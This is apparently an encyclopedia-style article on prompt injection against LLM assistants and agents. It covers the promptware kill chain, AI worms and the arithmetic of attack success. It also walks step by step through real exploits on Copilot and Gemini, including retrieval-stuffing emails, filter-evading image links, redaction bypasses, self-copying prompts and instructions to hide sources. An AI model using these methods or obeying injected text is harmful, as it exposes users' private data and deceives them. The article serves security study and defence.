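# Prompt injection chains and typographic jailbreaks against LLM applications

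## How LLM applications take in text, and how instructions get injected

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text by continuing the text it is given. The attacker puts instructions into something the application will read, such as an email, a web page or a picture, and the application follows them against the wishes of its developer or user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the idea to September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison named it, and notes that it was first seen as a way to manipulate a chatbot's answers. Developers have since connected LLMs to mailboxes, code repositories and browsers, so an injection can now start a chain of steps that ends in stolen data or in the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. A related family of attacks exploits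 how text is encoded, drawn or photographed. In a typographic jailbreak, for example, the attacker shows a model a picture of a written request that the model would refuse if it were typed.

### What the model receives

The developer of an email assistant, for example, writes a system prompt, a standing text that tells the model to summarise mail, answer questions about it, and send messages when the user asks. When a user, Maria, types "Summarise my ten latest emails", the application fetches the emails and combines them with the system prompt and her request into a single input for the model.

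The model receives these as a single sequence, not as separate documents. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. From the sequence of numbers, the model computes how probable each possible next token is; the software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. All the text and images available to the model at that moment make up its context window. Chats work the same way. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens", with control tokens to mark where each turn begins and whose it is. In the format that OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models, every message opens with a reserved token, number 200006, followed by the name of a role (system, developer, user, assistant, or the name of a tool), the content, and a token that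 closes the message.

Maria's mailbox may hold far more than fits in the context window. If she asks about a project, a search component picks the most relevant emails and the application pastes only those into the context, a process called retrieval. An outsider can get text into the context by sending her an email that matches a likely search. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built on this arrangement. In its harder levels, a simulated user asked about a topic, the retriever returned the ten best matches, and a contestant's email had to be among them to have any effect.

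The assistant can also act, although the model itself only writes text. The developer describes some functions in the context, for instance one that sends an email with a given text to a given address. When the model writes a call to that function in the prescribed format, the application stops the generation, runs the function and adds the result to the context as a new message. The model then continues from the longer text. These functions are called tools, and an LLM application that acts through them is called an agent. Many of the results that tools return contain text written by third parties.

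### The intended division and how it fails

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey that presents a taxonomy of injections named PIAtlas, write the context as a triple:

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the set of data segments: retrieved emails, tool outputs, web pages, and stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as information. An injection places the attacker's text x in u or in a segment of d so that the model treats x as a high-authority instruction and gives a response that breaks the rules in s or departs from the user's request. Because the software samples the model's output, the same context can produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on another. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's problem as a search for the x that makes the harmful response most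 probable.

The division can fail without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) gave Phi-3-medium the role of an email client and told it never to act on requests found in emails. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to reply with the subject "Confirm". The user had asked only for a summary, but the model sent the confirmation.

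To measure the weakness, Zverev and colleagues compare what a model g does with a short probe x in two positions, once among the data and once among the instructions:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

In this formula, s is the whole task prompt, D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E averages over many examples. A model that just joined its two inputs together would score zero. Practical tests use probes with an easily recognized answer. For example, the task might be to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch that ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered the question, which it should only have treated as text to judge. None of the models tested in 2024 reached high separation, and careful prompting or further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

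The cause is architectural. An LLM relates tokens to one another through a computation called attention, and *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON (2026)* points out that every token in the context window passes through the same attention mechanism, whether it comes from the user, a retrieved document or an attacker. The role markers are also tokens. They have authority only to the extent that training has taught the model to behave differently after them, and this learned behavior competes with everything else the model has learned about what instructions look like.

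Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied this competition in the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical snippets of neutral web text in the markers of each role and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which role's markers surrounded a token. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. With correct markers, the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as "reasoning". It scored 83% without any markers and still scored 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text, so the style of the passage outweighed its label. In real attacks, success rose with the confusion the classifier measured. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate was 2% where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. In an extended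 write-up, Ye and colleagues add that putting "User:" in front of a command hidden in a web page made the model represent it more like a genuine user's request.

The markers do have some effect, however. If an attacker types the characters of a turn marker into an email, the server's tokenizer may encode them as a single reserved token or as several ordinary fragments, and the two look identical in logs. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) compared these encodings in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. On three of four open-weight model families, encoding the markers as ordinary fragments lowered the success rate of forged turns by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the drop was only 8 points, because that model still treated the text as a real turn based on its wording. These results are consistent with models inferring authority from several cues at once. A defender can stop attackers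 from using the reserved tokens, but attackers can still imitate the wording of a turn.

Models don't reliably follow the rank order that vendors intend. OpenAI's documentation ranks the roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as five different ways to write the field names in a piece of data. It varied only where each instruction stood and which role carried it. In every Qwen model tested, an operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. On gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to respect the ranking, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted. Training can evidently make a large difference to which instruction wins, but the study included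 no attacker and no closed models.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. If a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input directly into it, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, and the database will execute it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the database a command with placeholders and supplying the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value even if it contains SQL.

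No such remedy exists for an LLM. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that an LLM only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between instructions and data. Methods that mark or detect untrusted text try to add that distinction from outside, so the post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection was. It proposes treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. Designers should assume that this will happen and limit the consequences.

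A further difficulty is that the contents of d have to influence the email assistant's output, or the summary would be worthless. If Maria writes "Do what Anna asks in her last email", the assistant should act on a sentence in the data. Databases don't have this problem, because no honest visitor needs the name field to be a command.

The analogy is right about the cause, since Brodt and colleagues trace both attacks to a lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted input. They object to what it suggests about scale. Damage from SQL injection is typically confined to the database and its outcome is deterministic, whereas a prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to access and may work only some of the time. Zverev and colleagues were more hopeful, citing SQL injection and processors that can mark regions of memory as non-executable as a path for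 LLM research to follow. The LLMON work attempts this by training models on typed blocks that keep instructions apart from data. But training only makes a model more likely to respect those blocks, whereas a parameterised query enforces the separation every time. On present evidence, the NCSC's reading is the safer one to build on.

### Direct and indirect injection, and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types x into u, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore the shop's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts x in material that the application will read later, so x arrives in d and the user is the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and described several routes for it. An attacker can plant text on a web page for a search engine to retrieve, email it to an assistant that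 reads the inbox, or trick people into pasting it. Maria's assistant is exposed to the email route, and the attacker needs only her address. A single poisoned web page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Writers often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and those who distinguish them do so in different ways. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal (forbidden content) and its target (the model's own training). They define an injection by its mechanism, which is attacker text overriding the instructions of an application or a user. Some attacks meet both definitions. If attacker text makes a support bot recommend a competitor, that is only an injection. A trick question that coaxes forbidden content from a bare model is only a jailbreak, because there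 is no system prompt to override.

Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection ends once the attacker's text is in the context window, and jailbreaking then gets the model past a boundary that would have stopped it. They count prohibitions in the system prompt among these boundaries, as well as safety training. Suppose the developer has told Maria's assistant never to write to addresses outside the company, and an injected email gets it to do so. Damianakis and Psounis would call this just an injection, while Brodt and colleagues would call it an injection followed by a jailbreak. Any count of how many attacks "involve a jailbreak" therefore depends on the definition. Using the word for safety training alone has a practical advantage, because the model's vendor is responsible for safety training and the application's developer is responsible for the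 rest. Under either definition, many injections need no jailbreak, because they ask for something the assistant is meant to do, such as sending email, which no safety training forbids.

### Images

Many assistants now run on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text. In the most common design, the software cuts the image into small square patches, and a neural network called a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers that describe what they show. A second, smaller network converts these lists into the form that the language model uses internally for text tokens. The language model then processes them in the same sequence as the tokens of the system prompt and the user's message. Training on captions, documents and screenshots has taught these models to read text in images, so words in a photograph can have much the same effect as typed words. However,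 words in an image don't pass through the tokenizer, and a filter that inspects only typed text misses them. In the triple, an image in an email is another segment of d.

### How researchers count success

Attacks are usually measured by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of test prompts, on which the attack achieves its goal. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success. In the LLMail-Inject contest, 839 participants produced 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of these made the assistant call its email tool, and about 3,000 did so undetected by any active defence, so the same contest yields a rate of roughly 14% or 1.4%. The rate also depends heavily on which prompts are tested. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, has an ASR below 5% on older template-based benchmarks, but Abdelnabi and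 colleagues measured 32% on attacks from their contest.

An attacker can also try more than once. In best-of-k sampling the attacker makes k attempts, with the same text or with variations on it, and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and about 87% in a hundred. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. An ASR of 2% over many test prompts could mean that every prompt works one time in fifty, or that one prompt in fifty always works and the others never do. Repeating each prompt a hundred times would raise the rate to 87% in the first case and leave it at 2% in the second. The contest set no penalty for failure, but outside the laboratory repeated attempts can expose the attacker.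 David C recommends logging an assistant's failed tool calls, and a company that does so may notice an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

### When an injection can steal data

Whether a successful injection does harm depends on what the application can reach. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Maria's assistant meets all three with a single mailbox, because it reads her private mail, anyone can write to her, and it can send messages. The hardest level of LLMail-Inject also combines these conditions. The user asks about a budget, the attacker's email is among those retrieved, and the attacker wins if the assistant sends out a profit forecast from a different email.

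An agent that lacks one of the three can still do damage, such as by deleting mail, but it cannot pass secrets to a stranger. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed reported thefts by blocking the route the data took out, which left the model just as likely to follow injected text. Finding every such route is hard. If Maria's assistant lost its send function and could only write summaries, its window might still load pictures from web addresses in a summary, and a web address can carry stolen text to the server that receives the request.

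## The stages of a multi-step injection attack

For a secret to leave Maria's mailbox in a picture's address, the attacker's email has to reach the model, the model has to follow its instructions, and the window has to load the picture. Brodt and colleagues generalise such sequences into a seven-stage "promptware kill chain": initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Promptware is their word for prompts that work like malware once an LLM application reads them. The term "kill chain" comes from conventional security, where Lockheed Martin used it in 2011 to describe the steps of an intrusion so that defenders could look for one to break.

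Attackers can skip stages, merge them or run several at once. A single email can carry the instructions for most of the chain. Brodt and colleagues offer the model as an aid to thinking and do not claim that it fits every attack. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) divides injected prompts into functional parts, such as the task and the instruction to persist, and maps these parts to the stages.

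### Entry, escalation and reconnaissance

Every chain requires initial access, in which the attacker gets text into the context window by writing it somewhere the application will read.

Privilege escalation is the jailbreaking step, in which an attacker gets the model past its restrictions, for example through role-play. The model then takes actions or produces content that it would otherwise have withheld. An attacker who asks only for ordinary actions, such as sending an email, can skip this step. Yet only three of the 36 incidents that Brodt and colleagues collected lack it, largely because the researchers define it broadly. Their table counts automatic tool use by Microsoft 365 Copilot as privilege escalation, as well as the automatic retrieval behind EchoLeak, a theft of data from the same product.

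In a prompt injection attack, reconnaissance happens after the injection, whereas in a conventional intrusion attackers study the target before they enter. The injected prompt gets the model to list the tools, files and data stores it can reach, and the next step depends on what it lists. This requires a model that can reason about its own context. It helps most when the attacker cannot know the target in advance, as with a poisoned web page that any assistant might open. Most attackers write for one known product and plan the later steps beforehand, so they skip this stage. Only one of the 36 incidents includes it.

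### Two kinds of persistence

Without persistence, the attacker must repeat the injection for every interaction. To persist, the injected text must get into a store that the application will read again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence by how the text returns to the context window.

In retrieval-dependent persistence, the injected text stays in an email, a document or a calendar invitation and reaches the model only when a search retrieves it. For example, an injected email about the budget has no effect when a user asks about holidays, but the application retrieves it when she asks about the budget. The attacker often needs no extra step to achieve this persistence, because the email used for initial access stays in the mailbox.

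Retrieval-independent persistence uses the application's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", which the application adds to every conversation whatever the subject. The injected text must first make the model write to that memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a case in which a user shares a file with ChatGPT, and ChatGPT saves the file's instructions to memory. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers any question.

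Brodt and colleagues write that this second form guarantees reactivation, while retrieval leaves it to chance. Later measurements only partly support the claim of guaranteed reactivation. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that loads its configuration files into the system prompt at every start. They got instructions into such a file in 90 trials and restarted the agent five times in each. The instructions were still in the file at the end of every trial, but the agents carried them out on only 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the instructions had arrived.

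### Remote control

Command and control (C2) lets an attacker send new orders to an application that is already compromised. It requires persistence because the application must keep a standing instruction to check for orders. The application must also be able to fetch attacker-controlled text from the internet. Otherwise, it can only repeat what the attacker wrote in the original injection.

*AI Domination*, from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration called ChatGPT ZombAI that met both requirements. The victim used ChatGPT to read a GitHub issue, a public discussion page on a code-hosting site, and text on the page made ChatGPT store an instruction in memory. At the start of each new conversation, ChatGPT then opened another GitHub issue and followed the instructions there. ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so the stored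 instruction included a counter that sent it to the next numbered issue each time. Rehberger could change the name that ChatGPT remembered for the user, or start its image generator, without contacting the victim again.

ChatGPT would open only permitted sites, including GitHub. An attacker needed a different site to get data out, because outsiders cannot read GitHub's server logs. Rehberger found that ChatGPT would also contact Microsoft's Azure storage service, where account holders can see incoming requests. OpenAI received the report in early October 2024.

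Attackers can skip C2, as they did in 34 of the 36 incidents. The two exceptions are ZombAI and Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot whose persistence lasted only as long as the session. Attackers who can run code on the victim's machine can more simply install conventional malware with its own control channel, using the LLM only to gain access.

Newer agents make prompt-based control easier because they run on a schedule. In Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, published after the 36-incident dataset closed, injected text altered a file that OpenClaw reads every 30 minutes by default. NanoClaw, a related agent, has no such file, so the injection created a scheduled task instead. However, some hijacked agents followed the orders only in part, one stopped following them, and one detected the planted instruction while summarising the day's notes.

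### Spread from one victim to the next

Lateral movement needs a channel from the compromised component to another. It gives the attacker more victims, or abilities that the first component lacked. On a single device, one application can open another. Brodt and colleagues cite an attack on Google Assistant in which text in a calendar invitation made the assistant launch Zoom and stream video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. Attackers can skip this stage if the first application already reaches what they want, and 25 of the 36 incidents did not include it.

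Injected text can also copy itself between users. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm named after the internet worm of 1988. It targets email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve from it when drafting messages. The attacker's email contains a role-play jailbreak, an instruction to copy the whole text into the reply, and a task, in this case listing private details from the other retrieved emails. When the user later asks for a draft and the retriever picks this email, the model puts the copy and the private details into the draft. The user sends it, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process repeats there.

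Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on their own assistant, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash and held real emails from 20 Enron employees. Each mailbox contained 100 emails plus the worm. With 20 emails in the context, the combined success rate was about 20%, or one new infection for every five messages, both for replies and for drafts that the model expanded. The attack probably looks more effective in this test than it would in real mailboxes, which hold thousands of messages. Twenty emails are about a fifth of a test mailbox, so even a retriever that chose at random would have picked the worm a fifth of the time. An attacker can compensate for a larger mailbox by writing about subjects that the victim often discusses.

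Once retrieved, the text kept working through many handovers. In a separate test that placed the worm in the context at every step, it copied itself and extracted data in over 90% of runs up to the eleventh handover, and in 40% to 80% by the twentieth. Morris II sends the private details to whoever the user was writing to, because the application sets the recipient and the model cannot redirect the email to the attacker. This is not exfiltration in the strict sense, and a user who reads the draft before sending it can see the details. Cohen and colleagues kept the experiment in the laboratory to avoid releasing a worm.

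Copying is less reliable when each model has to rewrite the text. Zhang and colleagues let their OpenClaw worm run for up to five handovers. Chains averaged 3.0 handovers when agents passed the instructions on in their own messages, because the wording became vaguer and less authoritative at each step. They averaged 4.8 when agents recommended an add-on package that contained the instructions, because every victim received an identical file.

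*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied how injected text spreads between agents inside one application. In its data-theft scenario, an agent that reads documents takes in the injected text and passes it on. An agent with database access adds private records to it, and an agent that writes code sends them to the attacker. No single agent has the access to do all of this. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, success was about 20% lower than with a shared history, because one agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain. Text that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent when histories were partial. With a shared history and more than three agents, however, data theft worked slightly better when the text did not copy itself, because the agents had less to do.

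Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, with one infected at the start. The infection spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uninfected agents remained, reaching all ten agents of the smallest town in about five turns. To keep spreading, the injected text had to stay among the three highest-ranked memories that each agent recalled. GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 out of 10 for importance, so the infection died out after three turns. When the text also included an instruction to give it the top score, GPT-4o rated it 10 and agents kept recalling it. Brodt and colleagues record no persistence for this study and hold that lateral movement is possible without it, but the spread in the simulated town relied on retrieval-dependent persistence.

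### Actions on objective

The last stage is the harm itself, such as stolen data, a fraudulent payment, an opened window in a smart home, or attacker code running on a computer. An attack can cause such harm only if the application has the relevant permissions, which also limit the damage. In Brodt and colleagues' scheme, code execution is the most serious outcome because it can start a conventional intrusion that no longer involves the LLM.

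A longer chain is not necessarily more harmful. In November 2024, someone got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000 with a three-stage chain that succeeded on the 482nd attempt. Several attacks in the dataset also took only three stages to reach code execution.

### The record of 36 incidents

Brodt and colleagues coded 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper's text gives conflicting totals, but its tables consistently show that 22 of the 36 reached four or more stages and none reached more than five.

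| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Initial access | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Privilege escalation | 2 | 11 | 20 |
| Reconnaissance | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Command and control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lateral movement | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Actions on objective | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Five stages | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The average number of stages rose mostly between 2023 and 2024, from 2.7 to 3.75, though the 2023 figure is based on only three incidents. It then rose only to 3.95 in the last period. Brodt and colleagues read this as a steady increase. The share of incidents with four or more stages rose from 58% in 2024 to 71% in the last period, but two more chains of that length in 2024 would have closed the gap. Morris II reached five stages in March 2024, and no later incident in the dataset has had more.

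Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so the table also partly reflects what a few people decided to try. Rehberger is behind 12 of the 36 cases. Of the nine five-stage attacks, two are Rehberger's and three come from papers co-written by Ben Nassi, who also co-wrote the kill chain paper. Coding decisions add to the trend too. Brodt and colleagues count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistent, but not a poisoned web page from 2023, although the page also stays in place for the next visitor.

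Part of the growth is still real, because products changed. Attackers could not plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory until it had a memory feature, and they cannot run commands through a coding assistant that has no terminal. The dataset is therefore good evidence of which attacks applications have made possible, but it provides little evidence of how often criminals carry out such chains.

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) counts a multi-step attack as observed only if a single case includes every step, so laboratory results for the separate steps are not enough. Matsuoka studied a scenario in which a dormant instruction spreads across many agents and later triggers mass deletion, and found published support for each component but no documented case of the whole attack up to August 2026.

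### The arithmetic of a chain

If a chain has n steps and each succeeds independently of the others, its chance of success is the product of the individual chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about 33% of the time. If a defender cuts any one step's success rate to 10%, the rate for the whole chain falls to about 4%, and blocking one step completely reduces it to zero. *SynChain* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, applies the same reasoning to longer tasks. Each additional subtask multiplies the attacker's chance of success by a factor below one, and in all three agent frameworks tested, success collapsed beyond three subtasks.

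Blocking a step stops only the attacks that depend on it. A perfect block on persistence would leave 19 of the 36 recorded attacks untouched, and one on command and control (C2) would leave 34. Every attack needs initial access and a final action. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted attack emails by how far they got. The largest group, about half, reached the context but were caught by a detector. A few made the agent call its email tool but failed because the message had the wrong content or, less often, the wrong address. The paper recommends separate checks for suspicious text at the start and for the details of the tool call at the end.

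Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is misleading when the steps are not independent. In the AgentWorm measurements with the model GLM-5, the worm's instructions persisted in 64% of trials, ran in 61% and spread in 63%. The product of these rates predicts that about 25% of trials would complete all three steps, but 56% did. Nearly every agent that accepted the instructions went on to run them. Some of the gap comes from pooling easy and hard cases, since the worm succeeded in 90% of trials when it arrived as an add-on package and in 39% when it arrived as a direct message. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of each step succeeding given that all earlier steps have succeeded.

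If failures at different steps are positively correlated, so are successes, and the chance of surviving every step is higher than the product of the chances for each step, as it was with GLM-5. *SynChain* incorrectly argues that positive correlation makes it lower.

Defences that share weaknesses have the same problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact rate at which attacks get through two safeguards that face the same input:

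ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which attacks pass each safeguard, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If each safeguard lets 20% of attacks through, the pair lets through 4% when they are independent, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when they always fail on the same inputs. A second safeguard therefore helps most when it works differently from the first.

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that each step depends on the one before it. With another model, Kimi-K2.5, Zhang and colleagues found that the worm's task ran in 48% of trials but the worm spread in 55%. Some agents refused the harmful command but still passed the instructions on to others. A defence that only blocked such commands would have protected those machines without stopping the worm.

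Repeated attempts raise the attacker's odds of success. A chain that works 33% of the time would succeed at least once in five independent tries with a probability of about 86%. Real retries are correlated, which helps the defender, because a model that has refused once is more likely to refuse again. First attempts against GLM-5 succeeded 48% of the time. Three independent attempts would raise that to about 86%, but the measured figure was 56%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that the most successful type of injection worked on a small Qwen model in about 50% of attempts. Ten independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, while sending the same prompt ten times raised the success rate to 93.6%.

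## Chains against real products, followed step by step

### EchoLeak: theft by email without a click

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, carried out the attack that was hypothetical for Maria's assistant, stealing mail through the address of a picture. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and Teams chats. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can send them an email. The attack was zero-click, meaning that the victim does nothing beyond using the application as usual. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account.

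The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft uses to block prompt injections. Aim Labs phrased the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and the email passed. Such emails are hard to detect because people at work send each other instructions all day.

Next, Copilot's search had to pick this email when the victim asked a question. Ravia assumes that the search, like many others, converts each text into a point in a space where texts on similar subjects lie close together. A short email gets one point, so only questions near that point retrieve it. The search software splits a long email into pieces and gives each piece its own point, so Aim Labs sent a long email that repeated the same instructions under different office headings, such as leave of absence and new employee training. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various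 topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

Aim Labs had also considered a subtler method, altering characters at random. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, the kind of model that assigns the points, the similarity score between a text and its altered copy could be as low as 0.7, lower than the score for the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". In theory, an attacker could scatter copies across the whole space while keeping each one readable to the LLM. But Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot uses, so it could not place the copies, and the headings were enough.

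Once the email was in the context, it instructed the model to add the most sensitive information it could find there to a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. It is a specific form of David C's confused deputy. Ravia wants a separate name because a narrow name can lead to a narrow defence, as happened with one family of memory errors in conventional software. Aim has a commercial interest in the term because it has built a guardrail against scope violations.

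To reach the victim's screen, the address had to get past a filter that removes links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The filter recognised only links with the address directly beside the text. Markdown, the markup Copilot uses to format its answers, also allows the address to go on a separate line, and the filter missed those links. The attack still required the victim to click. Aim Labs removed that step by having Copilot write an image in the same form, since browsers load images automatically.

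The browser at first blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on the page's content security policy, Microsoft's list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The list did include many of Microsoft's own domains, and two of them hosted services that would fetch an outside address on request. The SharePoint service worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams service required nothing from the victim, so a Microsoft server passed the secret on. In the email, the attacker also told the supposed reader never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer.

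Anything in Copilot's context could leak this way, including the chat history and any file Copilot had retrieved for the question. According to a timeline compiled from public sources in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the chain privately and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. The flaw was published on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

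Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of an injection causing actual data theft from a production system. Ravia's claim is narrower and easier to defend. Earlier attacks had also extracted data, but they needed a user to point the chatbot at malicious material or could take only very restricted data.

### Reprompt: a session that keeps asking for orders

In Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis found in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot, the attacker sends instructions in stages, whereas EchoLeak's email contained them all. The attack starts when the victim clicks once on a link to Microsoft's genuine site. Like many AI services, Copilot accepts a question as part of a web address, fills it into the input field and runs it as soon as the page loads. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, an attacker can write the question in the link, and Copilot then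 runs it in the victim's logged-in session.

This entry point combines features of direct and indirect injection. The user is the victim, as in an indirect injection, but the attacker's text arrives in the user's message instead of in the data. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would follow the text, because the application has labelled it as the user's request.

Copilot had two safeguards against sending data out through a web address. First, it usually would not open an address unless the prompt gave a reason to, so Varonis wrapped the request in a small puzzle that seemed to require opening the address. Second, Copilot could remove sensitive data from an address before opening it. Varonis discovered that this check covered only the first request, so its prompt told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with a made-up secret phrase,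 Copilot removed the phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it intact on the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

The last part of the chain is command and control. The opening prompt told Copilot to continue with whatever the attacker's server sent back, and each reply contained a new question and a new address for the answer. In the published example, the server sent a fixed list of questions covering, in order, the user's local time, the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. Because the server receives each answer before it sends the next question, an attacker could instead adapt the questions, for instance by asking about clients after an answer revealed the victim's profession. The exchange continued even after the victim closed the Copilot tab.

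Varonis argues that tools on the victim's computer cannot detect the theft, because the opening prompt does not show what the attacker will ask for. It is true that the prompt did not reveal which data would be stolen, but it did contain an order to obey an outside server, and a filter could look for that order without knowing what the server would send.

TechRepublic's *How 'Reprompt' Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's patch to January 2026. The flaw did not affect companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June 2026 Varonis announced a similar chain, SearchLeak, in Copilot's enterprise search. SearchLeak also starts with a prompt inside a link, and it exposes more data because the assistant can read whatever the employee can read. Varonis has also reported a one-click attack on Atlassian's assistant. Patching one product evidently did little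 to protect others that run a prompt straight from a link.

### "Invitation Is All You Need": a trigger that waits

The structure of Google's Gemini assistants should make a chain difficult. One LLM, the orchestrator, responds to the user, plans the work and assigns tasks to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, email and smart-home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent returns only its output, not its context. An injection that takes over the calendar agent therefore has no direct way to reach the agent that controls the windows.

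In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), the attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events, the calendar agent reads the titles and includes them in its output, so the injected text enters the orchestrator's context as part of an ordinary list of meetings.

The text tells Gemini to wait until the user says something like "thank you" and then to operate a device in the home. The delay defeats a defence that Brodt and colleagues describe, in which some applications draw up a plan before they read any untrusted material and do not let the model change it afterwards. This protects the request in progress, but when the user says thanks, the application treats it as a new request and plans again with the attacker's text already in the conversation. The action also appears to follow from what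 the user just said.

In the researchers' own accounts and homes, Gemini opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights. On Android phones, where the assistant can launch other apps, the same method started the Zoom video stream that Brodt and colleagues cite. It could also open a web page that revealed the victim's approximate location through the phone's IP address. Another attack used two invitations to steal the titles of six meetings. Text in one invitation made Gemini add a URL containing the names of the day's events to its answer, and text in the other made it open that URL when the user said thanks. Opening the URL sent the titles to the attacker's server.

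Nassi and colleagues call this a "half-click" attack because the victim has to ask about meetings or emails, but does so several times a day anyway. It counts as zero-click under the definition used for EchoLeak. A calendar set to accept invitations only from known senders is a real obstacle. The researchers reply that most people probably keep the default setting, and that some likely attackers are people the victim knows, such as a spouse, a colleague or a former friend.

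Google's published defences for Gemini include injection classifiers, filtering of suspicious addresses and user confirmation. Nassi and colleagues write that these were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. They reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days. It then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers, and says that all users had them before publication. Google describes the techniques as theoretical, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

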